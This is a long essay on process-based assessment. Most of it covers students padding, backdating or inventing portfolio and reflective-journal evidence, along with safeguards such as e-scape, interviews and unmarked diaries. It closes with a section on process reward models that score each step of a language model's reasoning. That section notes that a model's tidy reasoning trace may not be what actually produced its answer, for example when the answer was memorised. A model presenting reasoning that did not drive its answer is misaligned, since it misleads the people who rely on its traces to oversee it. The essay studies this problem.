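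Atkinson blamed the syllabuses. They implied that pupils weren't designing unless they went through every stage of a set process and demonstrated each one, so pupils learned that designing meant "jumping through hoops in a pre-determined order". This helps to explain why a pupil might produce evidence after the work is done. If he thinks of a good design at once, he has no early alternatives to show, but he can still earn marks for them by drawing some afterwards. Since he already knows his final design, he can easily draw slightly worse ones that lead neatly up to it.

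### "Neat nonsense"

Mike Ive, a former chief inspector of design and technology in England, addressed a conference of the subject's advisers and inspectors in 2001. According to Stables, he called the work of pupils "neat nonsense" when they spent their time making a portfolio pretty instead of thinking about the project.

The complaint went on for at least a decade. Stables cites reports from 2002, 2004 and 2011 by Ofsted, the schools inspectorate for England, which linked producing evidence to superficial and superfluous work and to wasted time. Inspectors also thought it put boys off the subject. The 2011 report, *Meeting technological challenges*, drew on visits to primary and secondary schools over three years. Inspectors see many more classrooms than researchers who talk to seven pupils at one school, so their repeated reports of the same problem matter, although they described a general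 pattern and didn't count how many folders showed it.

Pupils can decorate pages early in a project. An hour spent on a title page in the first week could waste time, but it wouldn't mislead anyone about the order of events. Stables treats late production as a related danger, in which collecting evidence becomes a major activity and pupils create it "after the event" instead of "in the moment". She writes that teachers joke about marking portfolios by weight, and that some pupils do assume more pages will bring a higher mark.

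In *Assessment is for learning*, McLaren (2012) described the same thing in Scotland. She wrote that teachers and examination boards had been unsure what counted as evidence of creativity, and that their assessments seemed to promote an "artificial retrospective record" of what pupils thought an assessor might want to see. Having to record their thinking neatly at every stage slowed pupils down and put them off.

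McLaren offered this as background to her own project and didn't measure it. She was also trying out a version of e-scape, the digital portfolio system that Stables had helped to develop in England. Researchers who are building a replacement for the paper folder have some incentive to dwell on its faults, and they tend to cite one another. Their account is still believable, because inspectors and pupils complained of much the same things. It would be stronger if somebody had compared the dates pupils made their pages with the order in which they presented them.

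Pupils' own opinions of their portfolios aren't a perfect guide either. Stables describes a trainee teacher who said that keeping a digital portfolio had taught her to upload photographs but nothing about manufacturing. When researchers read the portfolio, they found thoughtful, detailed reflection on what she had made. Some pages that pupils dismiss as pointless may contain more of their thinking than they realise.

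Examination boards now discourage students from submitting too much material. In its report on the 2024 GCSE art examinations, Pearson (2024) praised schools for recognising that they didn't need to send very large amounts of evidence, which left pupils more time for their final pieces. AQA's *Report on the Examination* (2023) on A-level art and design found short, meaningful annotation a good guide to students' intentions, but was less positive about unnecessarily long notes, some of them in tiny, illegible handwriting.

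Pearson also called a detailed visual account of the "creative journey" a crucial part of a submission, and advised candidates to select enough convincing evidence to reflect their best performance. This is sensible advice for getting a good mark, but it also tells candidates to choose which parts of their process to show. The girl who kept her difficult designs at the back of her folder had done roughly what Pearson later advised.

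### Do the wrong students get the marks?

Critics of formulaic portfolios also worry that they penalise the most inventive students. Schools in England compete on published examination results, so a teacher who finds a kind of folder that reliably earns marks has good reason to teach it to the whole class. Well-organised pupils can follow the formula, but inventive pupils may have projects that don't fit it, which they must either cut back to fit or lose some marks.

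A group advising the government on the subject took this view. In *Assessing Design Innovation*, Bain, Kimbell and colleagues (2004) summarised its concern that the best grades went too often to "successful rule-followers rather than innovative designers". Their team at Goldsmiths, University of London, then tried out activities meant to let inventive pupils show what they could do.

*Bring out the 'wow' factor* (Lee and Lucas, 2005), an article in the teachers' newspaper TES, reported on these trials, which involved 400 students in 20 schools. Richard Kimbell, the professor in charge, told TES that the portfolio had become formulaic and safe. His evidence, which he called an indictment, was that two of the four most inventive students had predicted grades of C. This is weak evidence because four students are very few, the other two may have had excellent predictions, a predicted grade isn't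 a result, and Kimbell's team had drawn up the criteria for inventiveness themselves.

Atkinson (2004), in *A Comparison of the Relationship Between Creativity, Learning Style Preference and Achievement*, offers a better test. She studied 50 pupils (36 boys and 14 girls) taking GCSE design and technology in the North East of England. They drew their answers to a creativity test, which was scored for the number, variety and originality of their ideas. Atkinson sorted the pupils into four levels of creativity and compared their GCSE project marks, which their schools gave subject to an outside check.

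The least creative group averaged 31% and the most creative 61%. Marks didn't rise steadily with creativity, since the second-least creative group averaged 57% and the second-most creative 42%. Still, if the marking had mainly rewarded uncreative rule-followers, the most creative group shouldn't have scored highest and so far above the least creative group.

The pupils had also taken a computer test of cognitive style, which is supposed to measure how a person usually handles information. One scale runs from "Verbalisers", who tend to think in words, to "Imagers", who tend to think in pictures. The other runs from "Analytics", who tend to break information into parts, to "Wholists", who tend to take it as a whole. Atkinson compared the average project marks for each style at the top and bottom of the creativity range.

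| Cognitive style | Most creative pupils | Least creative pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Verbaliser | 73% | 29% |
| Imager | 50% | 33% |
| Analytic | 63% | 30% |
| Wholist | 53% | 32% |

Verbalisers were 23 points ahead of Imagers among the most creative pupils, but style made hardly any difference among the least creative. According to Atkinson, this was because Verbalisers set out their thoughts in a form that teachers could easily follow when marking. Imagers preferred to explain themselves in drawings, which weren't always easy to read, and they tended to avoid the notes that would have helped. On this account, creative pupils needed to be good at explaining as well as designing, and markers could miss some of the thinking of those who explained badly.

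This is plausible, since a marker can credit only thinking that is visible on the page. But the most creative group had only twelve pupils and, judging by its overall average of 61%, about half of them were Verbalisers. The 23-point gap is therefore between two groups of about six, and a couple of unusually good or bad projects could account for a lot of it. Atkinson also warned against inferring cause and effect from the figures. The Verbalisers may simply have designed better products.

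The style test is also open to doubt. Most people scored near the middle of the scale for words and pictures, and the cut-off between the two labels was close to the average. A score of 1.04 made a pupil an Imager and anything above 1.05 made them a Verbaliser, so a trivial difference on the day could change the label. Atkinson had expected Imagers and Wholists to be more creative, because earlier writers on cognitive style had linked them with divergent thinking, but Verbalisers and Analytics scored higher for creativity.

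The article is also inconsistent about which end of the scale is which. It defines Imagers as people with low scores, but then refers to scores of up to 4 as the extreme Imager end. That could easily be a slip in the writing, but if the same confusion got into the analysis, the 73% figure would apply to the pupils who thought in pictures.

Atkinson repeated the comparison with 54 university students who were training to teach the subject. The most creative Verbalisers averaged 65% and the most creative Imagers 63%, so the gap had nearly disappeared. The two samples aren't strictly comparable, because lecturers rated the university students' creativity from memory, and these students had chosen a subject that was compulsory for the school pupils. The university students may also have learned to annotate.

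Overall, the evidence is against the complaint that marks generally went to the wrong pupils. A narrower complaint, that some creative pupils lost marks because their thinking was hard to read, may be true, but the evidence for it is thin. A teacher who sees that happening will naturally tell the class to write more notes, which brings back the problem of pupils writing notes for the marker.

### Honesty in graded reflective writing

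Students write more in a process journal than in a design folder, and more of it is about their own thoughts and feelings. Researchers have surveyed students about whether they tell the truth in this sort of writing, but the figures come from health education, where trainee nurses and physiotherapists write about their encounters with patients. Szenes and Tilakaratna (2024), in *'I comply but deeply resent being asked to do so'*, note that such assignments are also increasingly popular in education, social work and business.

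The comparison with art is imperfect in two ways. A student nurse who admits to a mistake may fear that her teachers will think her unsafe, while a potter who admits that a bowl collapsed has much less to lose and may even gain marks. But a student who paints at home can invent almost any account of the previous fortnight, whereas a nurse's mistake usually has witnesses.

A 2013 survey by Maloney and colleagues is one of the few attempts to measure students' honesty. They surveyed third-year physiotherapy students who had written marked essays about their work with patients. Of 48 students, 34 replied anonymously, and 68% of those said they were at least 80% truthful about their experiences. Genua (2019) used the survey as a model for her own in *The Relationship Between the Grading of Reflective Journals and Student Honesty*.

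So about eleven of the 34 students didn't claim even that much. But "80% truthful" is hard to interpret. A student might give that answer because she had tidied up some dialogue, or because she had invented a patient and described everything else accurately. The students also questioned whether a reflection had to be based on a real event. Some may have seen the essay as an exercise in reflecting, for which an invented case would do. A student who believes her teacher agrees isn't trying to deceive anyone, but a teacher who reads her essay as factual will still be wrong about what happened.

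Genua studied whether grading was connected with honesty. She sent an online questionnaire to about 1,249 nursing students at five American colleges and universities. Only 53 replied, fewer than half the 113 she had calculated she needed. They rated statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"), and she grouped the ratings into scales, including separate ones for honesty, grading and embellishment.

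Students who scored higher on the grading scale also tended to score higher on the honesty scale, with a correlation of 0.375 that would be unlikely to arise by chance. Genua thought this agreed with earlier studies in which students found it hard to be honest when somebody was judging them, although at first sight a positive correlation suggests the opposite.

The result doesn't support either reading. The honesty scale included a statement that honesty in journals is important and another that it is difficult to be honest in a graded journal. A student could easily agree with both, so it is unclear what a high score means. The two scales also overlap, because the grading scale mixed approval of grading with a statement that the weight of the grade affects how truthful the student is.

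Researchers often use a statistic called Cronbach's alpha to check whether people answer the statements in a scale consistently, and 0.7 is a common minimum. The honesty scale scored 0.215 and the grading scale 0.115. One student chose "strongly disagree" for every statement in the questionnaire, and Genua included those answers. In a sample of 53, one such student can make unrelated scales appear correlated.

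Genua's embellishment scale was much more internally consistent, with an alpha of 0.895. Its correlation with the grading scale was 0.155, too weak to distinguish from no relationship in a sample of this size. Genua compared students' opinions rather than graded and ungraded journals, and a teacher would need the second comparison to know whether grading makes students less honest.

Probably the most useful question in her survey asked students whether they had always been honest in their reflective journals. Thirty said yes, sixteen said no and seven didn't answer. Only about 4% of the students she approached took part, so those figures can't be applied to the rest. But they show that some students will admit to dishonesty when nobody can identify them.

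Teachers often try to deal with this by urging students to be honest. In *The futile quest for honesty in reflective writing*, McGarr and Ó Gallchóir (2020) argue that teachers who take self-criticism as a sign that a student has listened are mistaken. They describe a range of techniques that students use to make themselves look good, from open self-praise to self-criticism. A student who admits a weakness can seem mature, perceptive and keen to improve, which is what the marker of a reflective essay hopes to find.

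This argument is about how such writing works, and it doesn't measure how many students do it on purpose. But it applies easily to art. If a teacher gives marks for learning from failure, a student whose bowl came out right the first time has an incentive to say that an earlier attempt collapsed. A sketchbook full of crossings-out isn't necessarily more honest than a neat one, since a student who knows that the teacher likes mess can produce it deliberately.

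*Medical Students' Honesty in Summative Reflective Writing* (Truykov, 2023) reviews research on how medical students see reflective work that counts towards their results. According to the review, assessment risks students "only emulating reflective practice" without engaging in it. A student might do this without saying anything false, by describing a real patient accurately and adding the feelings and lessons that the mark scheme calls for, much as D drew the three extra faces.

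### How often students invent evidence

Selection and ritual are the best documented of these habits. Pupils have described leaving out rough work and adding sketches for marks, and researchers watched the badge project turn into a ritual. Inspectors and specialists have long described students producing evidence late, but there are no measurements of it. All of these habits could be common without much fabrication.

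Clear examples of deliberate deception are much rarer in these studies. One of the forty pupils in Atkinson's 1994 interviews admitted that her older brother had done her final presentation drawing because she knew she couldn't make a good enough one herself. She had misrepresented who made the drawing, not the order in which the work was done. Her admission can't be used to estimate how common such deception was, because Atkinson was asking about drawing skills, not cheating, and other pupils may have had similar help without mentioning it.

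Studies that count invented sketches or journal entries in art and design are hard to find, though some may exist. For his doctoral thesis, *Making meaning of the sketchbook*, Webster looked closely at how students at a specialist art and design college use their sketchbooks. But he was studying how new technologies were affecting the sketchbook, not whether the pages were genuine.

The health surveys can't be used to estimate how many art students make up part of their process record. Their figures could be too low, because students may hide dishonesty even in an anonymous questionnaire, or too high, because students who resent reflective writing may be keener than others to answer a survey about it. "Not always honest" also covers everything from an exaggerated feeling to an invented patient. Some art students probably do make up part of their record, especially when a deadline is close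 and marks depend on pages they don't have, but any percentage would be a guess.

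## Live records, interviews and unmarked journals as safeguards

A student can draw three "rejected" ideas in the last week of a project because nobody collects the pages before then. E-scape, an English project whose team disliked portfolios that students assemble afterwards, tried to collect the evidence while students were still working. *E-scape portfolio assessment phase 2 report* (Kimbell, Wheeler and colleagues, 2007) describes a trial in summer 2006 with fifteen-year-olds at twelve schools.

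### Six hours with a pocket computer

The students had to design something that would help a person carry their pills and take the right ones. They had six hours over two mornings and worked in groups of three. Each had a paper booklet and a PDA, a pocket computer that could store drawings, typed notes, photographs and speech. The PDA took them through 23 short tasks in a fixed order.

The students began by handling ordinary objects, then had seven minutes to sketch a first idea on the screen. The system sent each sketch to the student's two teammates in turn, so that both could add to it, and then returned it. The student picked the best suggestions, drew them up in the booklet and typed notes about who would use the product. Students could then keep drawing or start making models.

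Six times, about once an hour, everyone stopped to photograph their work and record two voice notes of up to 30 seconds, one about what was going well and one about what needed more work. Near the end, they had 30 seconds to sell the design to company directors in an imaginary lift. Finally, they looked back over the whole portfolio and said what they would have done differently. The website displayed these last comments underneath the original entries, so a reader could separate what a student thought at the time from what they thought with hindsight, which are mixed together in a portfolio written up in the last week.

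The system could also show where an idea came from. One student sketched a dispenser based on a pencil from the collection of objects, while a teammate drew a caterpillar. The first student suggested using the caterpillar's antenna to dispense the pills, and each student combined the two ideas in the next set of drawings. With paper booklets, the researchers would have had to gather and cross-reference the whole group's work to trace this.

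The record was less raw than it sounds, because students could listen to a voice note, erase it and try again. The team allowed this because the students were new to the method and needed to feel comfortable with it. Their comments still leaned towards the positive, though less than in an earlier version on paper. Students also had to follow the script, so a portfolio can't show how they would have worked alone. A student who thinks best by modelling in clay, for example, still had to draw first. The boys who made electronic badges drew four faces because the task called for four. A timed prompt can also lead students to do something only because it is required, even if the record of when they did it is accurate.

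Kimbell and colleagues accepted that their questions would steer the answers, but the questions were good ones. They asked students what was going well and what wasn't while the students still had their models in front of them. This is close to what Ericsson and Simon advised, and it gives students less reason to invent motives than asking why they did something.

The recording devices failed so badly at the first trial school that the team couldn't assess its portfolios, and in the main trial 15% of students complained that the PDA was slow or crashed. Some students found it embarrassing to talk about their work with classmates nearby. 70% of students agreed that voice notes were good for explaining their ideas, but fourteen girls and only one boy strongly disagreed. The girls still got better results on average than the boys. A bigger limitation is that the method needs a supervised room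 and a short project, so no school could use it for a painting that takes four months, much of it at home.

A determined student could also fake part of her process by deliberately leaving a weak joint in her model in the second hour, worrying about it aloud and fixing it in the third. That takes planning, and these students had little chance to prepare because the pill task was new to them. Faking this would be easier if the same kind of task came up every year. In a later phase of e-scape, fifteen-year-olds at one school tried judging portfolios after finishing their own, and said they would have presented their work more persuasively if they had seen the judging first.

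Schools can get some of the benefit more easily. Stables quotes a 2011 Ofsted report on a school where students photographed their work on phones as it developed and added short notes about when and why they had changed it. The inspectors liked this, though they found such methods fairly rare. The photographs are better evidence, because a student could write the notes weeks later.

### Judging portfolios in pairs

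E-scape also changed the marking by using comparative judgement, in which an assessor decides only which of two portfolios is better. Seven judges assessed 249 portfolios this way. In the first round, each judge compared 140 random pairs. The second round paired portfolios that had similar results in the first, and a small third round concentrated on those near the grade boundaries. Most portfolios were compared at least 16 times in total.

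A statistical model then gives every portfolio a value for its quality. If portfolio A has the value $a$ and portfolio B has the value $b$, the probability that a judge prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{a-b}}{1+e^{a-b}}$$

Two equal portfolios each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the better one a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. The computer looks for the values that best fit all the judges' decisions.

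The judges spent up to ten minutes on each early pair, but about two minutes per pair by the end of the first round. That round took roughly 70 hours in total, or 17 minutes per portfolio.

The judges agreed very well. Reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in the values that isn't due to error. The values had a standard deviation of 2.458, and the typical error in a value was 0.646, which gives

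$$1 - \frac{0.646^2}{2.458^2} \approx 0.93$$

In the next phase of e-scape, in 2008, 28 judges compared 350 design and technology portfolios, with a reliability of 0.95. Koretz, McCaffrey and colleagues (1993), in *The Reliability of Scores From the 1992 Vermont Portfolio Assessment Program*, found that agreement between people marking Vermont's mathematics and writing portfolios was low on average. The comparison slightly favours e-scape, because its students all did the same task in the same order and its figure combines many judgements of each portfolio.

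There is also a technical reason to doubt the exact figure. In *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment*, simulations showed that using earlier results to choose the next pairs can push reliability above 0.8 even when the judgements are random. Suppose all the portfolios are equally good and the judges toss coins. Some portfolios win most of their early comparisons by luck and are then paired with other lucky winners. Because those opponents also have high values, winning about half the time is enough to keep their own values high. Against opponents from the whole range, winning half the time would have pulled them back towards the middle.

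E-scape chose pairs this way in its second and third rounds, so 0.93 is probably somewhat too high, but it is unlikely to be mostly an artifact of the pairing. Before the trial, six members of the research team had compared 20 older paper portfolios in pairs, and their results correlated at about 0.90 with the marks those portfolios had already received. The team had picked the 20 from across the whole range of marks, which made agreement easier than it would be for a typical class.

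Reliability across judges is also weak evidence of how a student would do on another task. Four of the schools gave 69 of the same students a similar design exercise on paper. The two sets of results had a correlation of only 0.2 for the girls and none for the boys. The correlation rose to 0.4 for the girls and just over 0.3 for the boys when the researchers left out five students who had done very well digitally and very badly on paper, but leaving out the cases that fit worst will usually raise a correlation. One student admitted to not taking the paper exercise seriously. Teachers can't assume that a precise score for two mornings' work accurately measures how well a student designs.

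### Why agreement is not honesty

The judges' agreement doesn't show that the portfolios were honest either. *Scale Separation Reliability* examined the statistic that e-scape used and found that it can be interpreted as a correlation between judges. The results were mixed on whether the statistic also shows how closely the scores match the real quality of the work. Even a perfect measure of quality wouldn't show whether the student had given a true account of making the work.

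Suppose the potter backdates a drawing of her steep-walled bowl, and seven judges all admire her foresight. They will consistently prefer her portfolio to a more honest one, and the reliability figure will be as high as if she had told the truth. It may even be higher, because a tidier story gives judges less to disagree about. In e-scape, the PDA's clock protected against backdating, and the judges added no further protection.

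Similarly, several readers may find a model's reasoning trace convincing, but their agreement doesn't show that its steps contributed to the answer.

### Questioning the student in person

The examiners of the Oxford Advanced Level in Design, introduced in about 1970, met every candidate to discuss the portfolio and the finished product. They knew the qualities they wanted to reward were hard to identify. According to an appraisal after the first year, which Stables quotes, much of the judgement "must be subjective and has to be taken on trust". At the end of that year, the organisers also exhibited the work and explained the basis for their decisions, so that other teachers could see what they had rewarded.

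Stables thinks these conversations made the assessment more reliable and more valid, meaning that it came closer to measuring what it was supposed to. This is plausible, although it is her judgement and not a measurement. An interviewer can ask follow-up questions, which someone who only reads the portfolio can't. If a student says she made the walls of her bowl steeper after two collapses, the examiner can ask which part gave way first and how wet the clay was. If she made the story up, she has to invent details on the spot that fit the rest of her portfolio.

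The examiner can also ask about something that isn't in the portfolio, such as how the student would change her bowl if it had to survive a dishwasher. This tests whether she understands the work, and a student who got somebody else to do it will often struggle. But a student who understands her bowl will probably answer easily even if she has tidied up her account of how she made it. In the choice-blindness experiments, people gave confident, detailed explanations of choices they had never made, and an examiner who treats a fluent explanation as proof would have believed most of them.

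Students can also use a chatbot to rehearse for interviews as often as they like. Interviews favour people who talk well under pressure. The students who disliked recording voice notes near their classmates might dislike talking to a stranger even more, and an examiner could easily mistake nerves for ignorance.

Interviews have gained new supporters because of AI. In *Is reflective writing a valid summative assessment in the era of GenAI?*, Furzer and Newton (2026) reviewed 18 publications on AI and reflective writing in the health professions. They suggest assessed discussions, with a supervisor or in a group, as one alternative to written reflections. They argue that even if a student used AI to write the reflection, talking about it would make her think about what it says. That is true, but the experience it describes may never have happened. The suggestion also rests more on argument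 than evidence, since none of the 18 publications tested whether interviews work better than essays.

Furzer and Newton warn that discussions could take a lot of resources. About half a million students a year submitted design and technology portfolios at the time of e-scape, so 15-minute interviews would have taken about 125,000 hours. Fifteen minutes per student is slightly less than the first round of e-scape's judging took. But interviews are harder to arrange because the examiner and the student have to be free at the same time, and the examiner still needs to look at the portfolio beforehand.

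### A diary that examiners do not mark

In the late 1990s, Visual Arts students in New South Wales, Australia, had to keep a Visual Arts Process Diary throughout their last two years of school. The Board of Studies, which ran the examination for the Higher School Certificate, the state's school-leaving qualification, excluded the diary from the final grade. It wanted the diary to remain a personal working document, and thought students would make it formulaic if examiners were going to see it.

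Schools could still use the diary in their own assessments. Wenger (2004) describes it as both a journal of how students made their art and a tool for assessing their performance and giving them feedback. This description comes from *What is an Authentic Assessment in Art?*, a doctoral thesis based on students' answers to questions about the diary. A student whose own teacher assesses the diary still has some reason to make it impressive, but inventing the whole process is riskier because the teacher saw her at work most weeks.

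In 1998 Richard Dunn, the dean of Sydney College of the Arts, told a committee reviewing the syllabus that he was surprised by the diary's exclusion. The examination grade for practical art rested on one major work, which he thought was too little evidence of a student's ability as an artist. Traditionalists on the board replied that art prizes also judge single works. That is a weak defence, because examiners are supposed to find out what a student can do, not just pick a good picture. But asking for several finished works could also meet Dunn's objection, without opening the diary to examiners.

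If a diary is unmarked, students lose the most obvious reason to make up entries, but they also lose a reason to write any. A teacher who requires the diary anyway has to check that it exists, and a student who has forgotten about it can write six weeks of entries the night before the check. The engineering students in Turns and colleagues' study had little at stake in their portfolios. Some learned a good deal, while one just wanted to finish quickly. Unmarked diaries would probably get a similar mix of responses.

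It is hard to say whether an unmarked journal would also be more honest. A researcher could test this by telling half the students on a course that the journal counts towards their grade and the other half that it doesn't, then comparing their entries with what teachers saw in the studio. The surveys of honesty in graded journals relied only on students' own accounts of what they had done. AI developers can make the same choice as the Board by leaving a model's reasoning trace out of the reward, and they can run this comparison far more easily than a school can.

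### Reflections written by a chatbot

Until recently, a student who wanted to invent a reflection had to write it. In the summer of 2025, Furzer and Newton searched for research on whether chatbots could write reflections for trainee doctors, nurses and other health professionals, and found that they did it well. In a study of pharmacy education by Li and colleagues, 45 reflections from ChatGPT scored an average of 4.3 out of 6, while 45 by students averaged 2.9. The students wrote theirs before ChatGPT came out, so they can't have used it.

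Readers had mixed success at telling students' reflections from AI-written ones. In one study, three experienced dentistry instructors identified the author correctly about 85% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They read only 20 reflections of each kind, and the researchers had deliberately used generic ones written in the third person. In another study, 28 educators couldn't reliably distinguish four reflections by medical students from four by Microsoft's Copilot. Markers said that Copilot's reflections had perfect spelling and grammar but lacked detail, whereas the students made mistakes and discussed their emotions. A student who knows this could ask a chatbot to include mistakes and emotions.

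The review is inconsistent about detection software. According to its main text, neither people nor software could reliably spot the ChatGPT reflections in Li and colleagues' study, but according to its summary table, the same study showed that trained software can detect them effectively. Perhaps software does well only when trained on that particular kind of writing. Either way, a teacher shouldn't accuse a student based on the software's result.

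People already seem to use chatbots in this way. Of 211 British doctors surveyed in 2024, more than half had used AI. Among those who had used text-generating AI, 37% had used it to write reflections for their professional portfolios, which was the most common use. In a Croatian study, software flagged 34% of 47 medical students' essays as partly or wholly AI-written, and the flagged essays were closer in style to the chatbots' essays than to the other students'. Both figures are uncertain, because the doctors had chosen to take part and some of the flagged essays may have been false alarms.

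Most of the studies were small, and it was often unclear whether markers knew which reflections came from a chatbot. Many didn't say which version of the chatbot they had tested. All the versions are now out of date, so today's students can presumably get better reflections than those in the review. Furzer and Newton concluded that written reflections done in the student's own time are difficult to justify as assessments that count towards a result. They also rejected a return to handwriting, because a student can copy out a chatbot's work by hand.

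An art student has to do a little more work to fake her creative process. Image generators can produce a page of rough sketches, but if her teacher wants a paper sketchbook, she still has to draw them. The annotations and the journal are easier to fake. Given a description of the finished bowl, a chatbot can quickly invent two plausible failures, a change of mind and a lesson learned.

### Version histories and dated drafts

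Some teachers look at how a text was written as well as at the text itself. Many word processors keep a version history, which stores timestamped earlier copies of a document. A writing log records every insertion and deletion. With either, a teacher can see whether an essay developed over three weeks or appeared all at once. Kimbell and colleagues had a similar idea in 2007 for coursework done outside the classroom. Time stamps would show when a student did the work, satellite positioning would show where, and voice notes would show, to some degree, who had done it.

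Dates help prevent backdating if the student doesn't control them. If the potter uploads a photograph of her envelope to the school's server on Monday, the drawing must have existed by Monday. But the server's date doesn't show how much earlier it was drawn, whether she drew it herself, or what she was thinking.

A student can also produce a convincing log without doing the thinking. She can ask a chatbot for a rough draft, then for some doubts about it, then for a better draft, and type each one in on a different evening. The log will be accurate, since she did type those words at those times. The extra work, compared with pasting in a finished essay, may deter students who cheat because they have run out of time, but it won't do much to deter a student who starts early.

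Some honest students will look suspicious. If a student drafts on paper and then types up the result, her log will look much like that of a student who copied from a chatbot. A student who writes quickly may look suspicious too. Teachers would have to find time to read the logs, and students would have to put up with a permanent record of every clumsy sentence, which might make them less willing to try things out. None of the publications in Furzer and Newton's review tested version histories or writing logs, so the review doesn't show how often these records would mislead a teacher.

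### Whether to go on marking the process

The argument for dropping process marks is that they give students a reason to fabricate evidence, which teachers often can't recognise, and that chatbots have made the written part almost effortless. If a pottery examination marked only the finished bowl, students wouldn't need to pad their records, and nobody would earn marks for a persuasive account of the glaze.

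But a student can also get help with the finished work, like the girl whose older brother did her presentation drawing. Teachers can't tell who made a bowl just by looking at it, which is partly why they asked for process records in the first place. Marking only results would also change what students attempt. If the whole mark depends on one bowl, a sensible potter will make a safe one, and she will get no credit for a dozen careful glaze tests that failed. Some pupils who sketch only for the marks would probably stop, even though sketching helps them design.

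These arguments apply more to some kinds of process evidence than to others. A supervised session gives an examiner good reason to believe the student did the work, and a conversation gives some reason to believe she understands it. Both seem worth marking where a school can afford them. A long reflection written at home is now such poor evidence that marking it mostly rewards willingness to produce it, though writing it may still help the student.

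A pottery course could combine the better parts of these methods. Students would keep a diary that nobody marks, upload a photograph of their work each week, and bring both to a marked conversation about the finished bowl. Padding the diary would do little for them, because the examiner might ask about it, while notes on what actually happened would help them answer. The diary would still affect their marks indirectly, and they could still write it the night before and memorise it.

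## How process rewards score a model's steps

To reward a model's process, software scores each step of its reasoning trace, and a formula combines the step scores into a score for the solution. This is more like a teacher putting a tick or a cross beside each line of a long calculation than an art examiner giving a whole sketchbook one mark for recording.

### From step scores to one number

In symbols, where $a$ is the model's answer and $a^*$ is the correct one, the outcome reward is:

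$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = a^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A process reward needs a judgement of each step. Software can rarely check reasoning in ordinary language, so developers use an estimate. In *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025), the score of step $t$ is the probability that it contains no error, given the question $Q$ and the trace so far:

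$$r_t = P(\text{no error in step } t \mid Q, s_1, \dots, s_t)$$

The scorer is usually a language model itself. At the end of each step, it assigns probabilities to two markers, one meaning "no error" and the other meaning "error". The step's score is the probability of the "no error" marker.

To compare whole solutions, developers can multiply the step scores, $r_1 \times r_2 \times \dots \times r_T$. If each score is accurate, the product is the probability that the solution has no errors. They can also use the minimum, which is the score of the weakest step. The product penalises longer solutions. Twenty steps that each score 0.97 have a product of 0.54 but a minimum of 0.97. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI noted this bias but used the product because the choice made little difference. Their scorer picked a solution with the right answer on 78.2%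 of test problems using the product and 77.6% using the minimum. Adding the scores instead favours longer solutions, as in the pencil example.

### Three solutions that all end correctly

Suppose a potter makes 12 bowls a day for five days. A quarter of them crack in the kiln, and she sells the rest for £8 each. How much money does she take? Three traces all give the right answer, £360. The step scores, in brackets, are made up but realistic.

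| | Solution A | Solution B | Solution C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 12 × 5 = 60 bowls (0.95) | 12 + 12 + 12 + 12 + 12 = 60 bowls (0.85) | 12 × 5 = 60 bowls (0.97) |
| Step 2 | A quarter of 60 is 15 (0.90) | Half of 60 is 30, and half of 30 is 15 (0.85) | 60 ÷ 4 = 15 cracked bowls (0.97) |
| Step 3 | 60 − 15 = 40 (0.40) | 60 − 5 − 5 − 5 = 45 (0.85) | 60 − 15 = 45 (0.97) |
| Step 4 | 40 × £9 = £360 (0.90) | Double 45 three times: 90, 180, £360 (0.85) | 45 × £8 = £360 (0.97) |
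| Outcome reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Product of step scores | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.89 |
| Minimum step score | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

Solution A contains a subtraction error and then uses the wrong price, and the two errors cancel. The scorer marks down the bad subtraction but not the wrong price, perhaps because 40 × 9 really is 360. Solution B is sound but clumsy, and the scorer marks every step down slightly because few people would do the sum that way.

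The model may not have used the steps in Solution C to reach its answer, even though they are laid out as clearly as a textbook's. Suppose its training data included almost the same problem, so that 360 was already the likely answer before it wrote anything. If it would have ended with 360 whatever the steps contained, the answer was a guess from memory.

The outcome reward gives all three traces the same score. The process reward puts B above A, which is right because A's method would fail if the numbers changed. It puts C first because every step in C is valid, and the scorer has judged those steps correctly. A teacher who wanted a worked solution to show the class should choose C, but a developer who wanted to strengthen the reasoning that leads to right answers would be wrong to reward it over the others.

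Using the minimum, the sum or the average instead of the product gives the same order. Even a perfect scorer would give B and C full marks and leave them tied. Step scores measure whether the steps are valid, so finding out whether those steps produced the answer takes a separate test of faithfulness.

### Labels from people

A process reward model learns from example steps that already have labels, $y_t$, equal to 1 for a valid step and 0 for an invalid one. Training adjusts the scorer to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

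$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left[ y_t \log r_t + (1-y_t) \log (1-r_t) \right]$$

A score of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the loss if the step is valid and 2.30 if it is invalid, so confident mistakes increase the loss the most. An outcome reward model can use the same formula with a single label for the whole solution.

For their 2022 comparison of process and outcome rewards, Uesato and colleagues had people label the steps in a model's solutions. Raters saw the problem, a correct solution and the model's solution, and looked for the first major mistake, meaning a step that stated something false or that nobody could build on without undoing it. Every step before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and every step after it counted as incorrect. The researchers discarded about a fifth of the data because raters disagreed too often or found the problem ambiguous, which left 9,856 step labels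 from 1,560 solutions.

Lightman and colleagues collected about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, mostly to harder competition problems. Their labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first negative one. Neutral steps, which were correct but made no progress, counted as positive in scoring, so a true but pointless remark lowered a solution's score very little. The team mostly showed labellers solutions that the current scorer rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer, since at least one step in each must have been scored incorrectly. In a smaller simulation, choosing solutions in roughly this way made each label about as useful as 2.6 labels on randomly chosen solutions.

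The labellers' instructions also required any calculation in a step to be easy to verify. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends process reward models beyond mathematics, similarly counts a step as bad if it takes a lot of effort to check. These rules are sensible because errors in long calculations are easy to miss, but they also mean that a correct step can get the same label as a false one because it is hard to follow. Atkinson thought that creative pupils who explained themselves in drawings lost marks for much the same reason.

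### Labels from continuations

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with computation. They defined a good step as one that could lead to the right answer. To label a step, they gave the trace up to that point to a second model, had it finish the solution $N$ times, and counted the successes:

$$y_t = \frac{\text{number of continuations that reach } a^*}{N}$$

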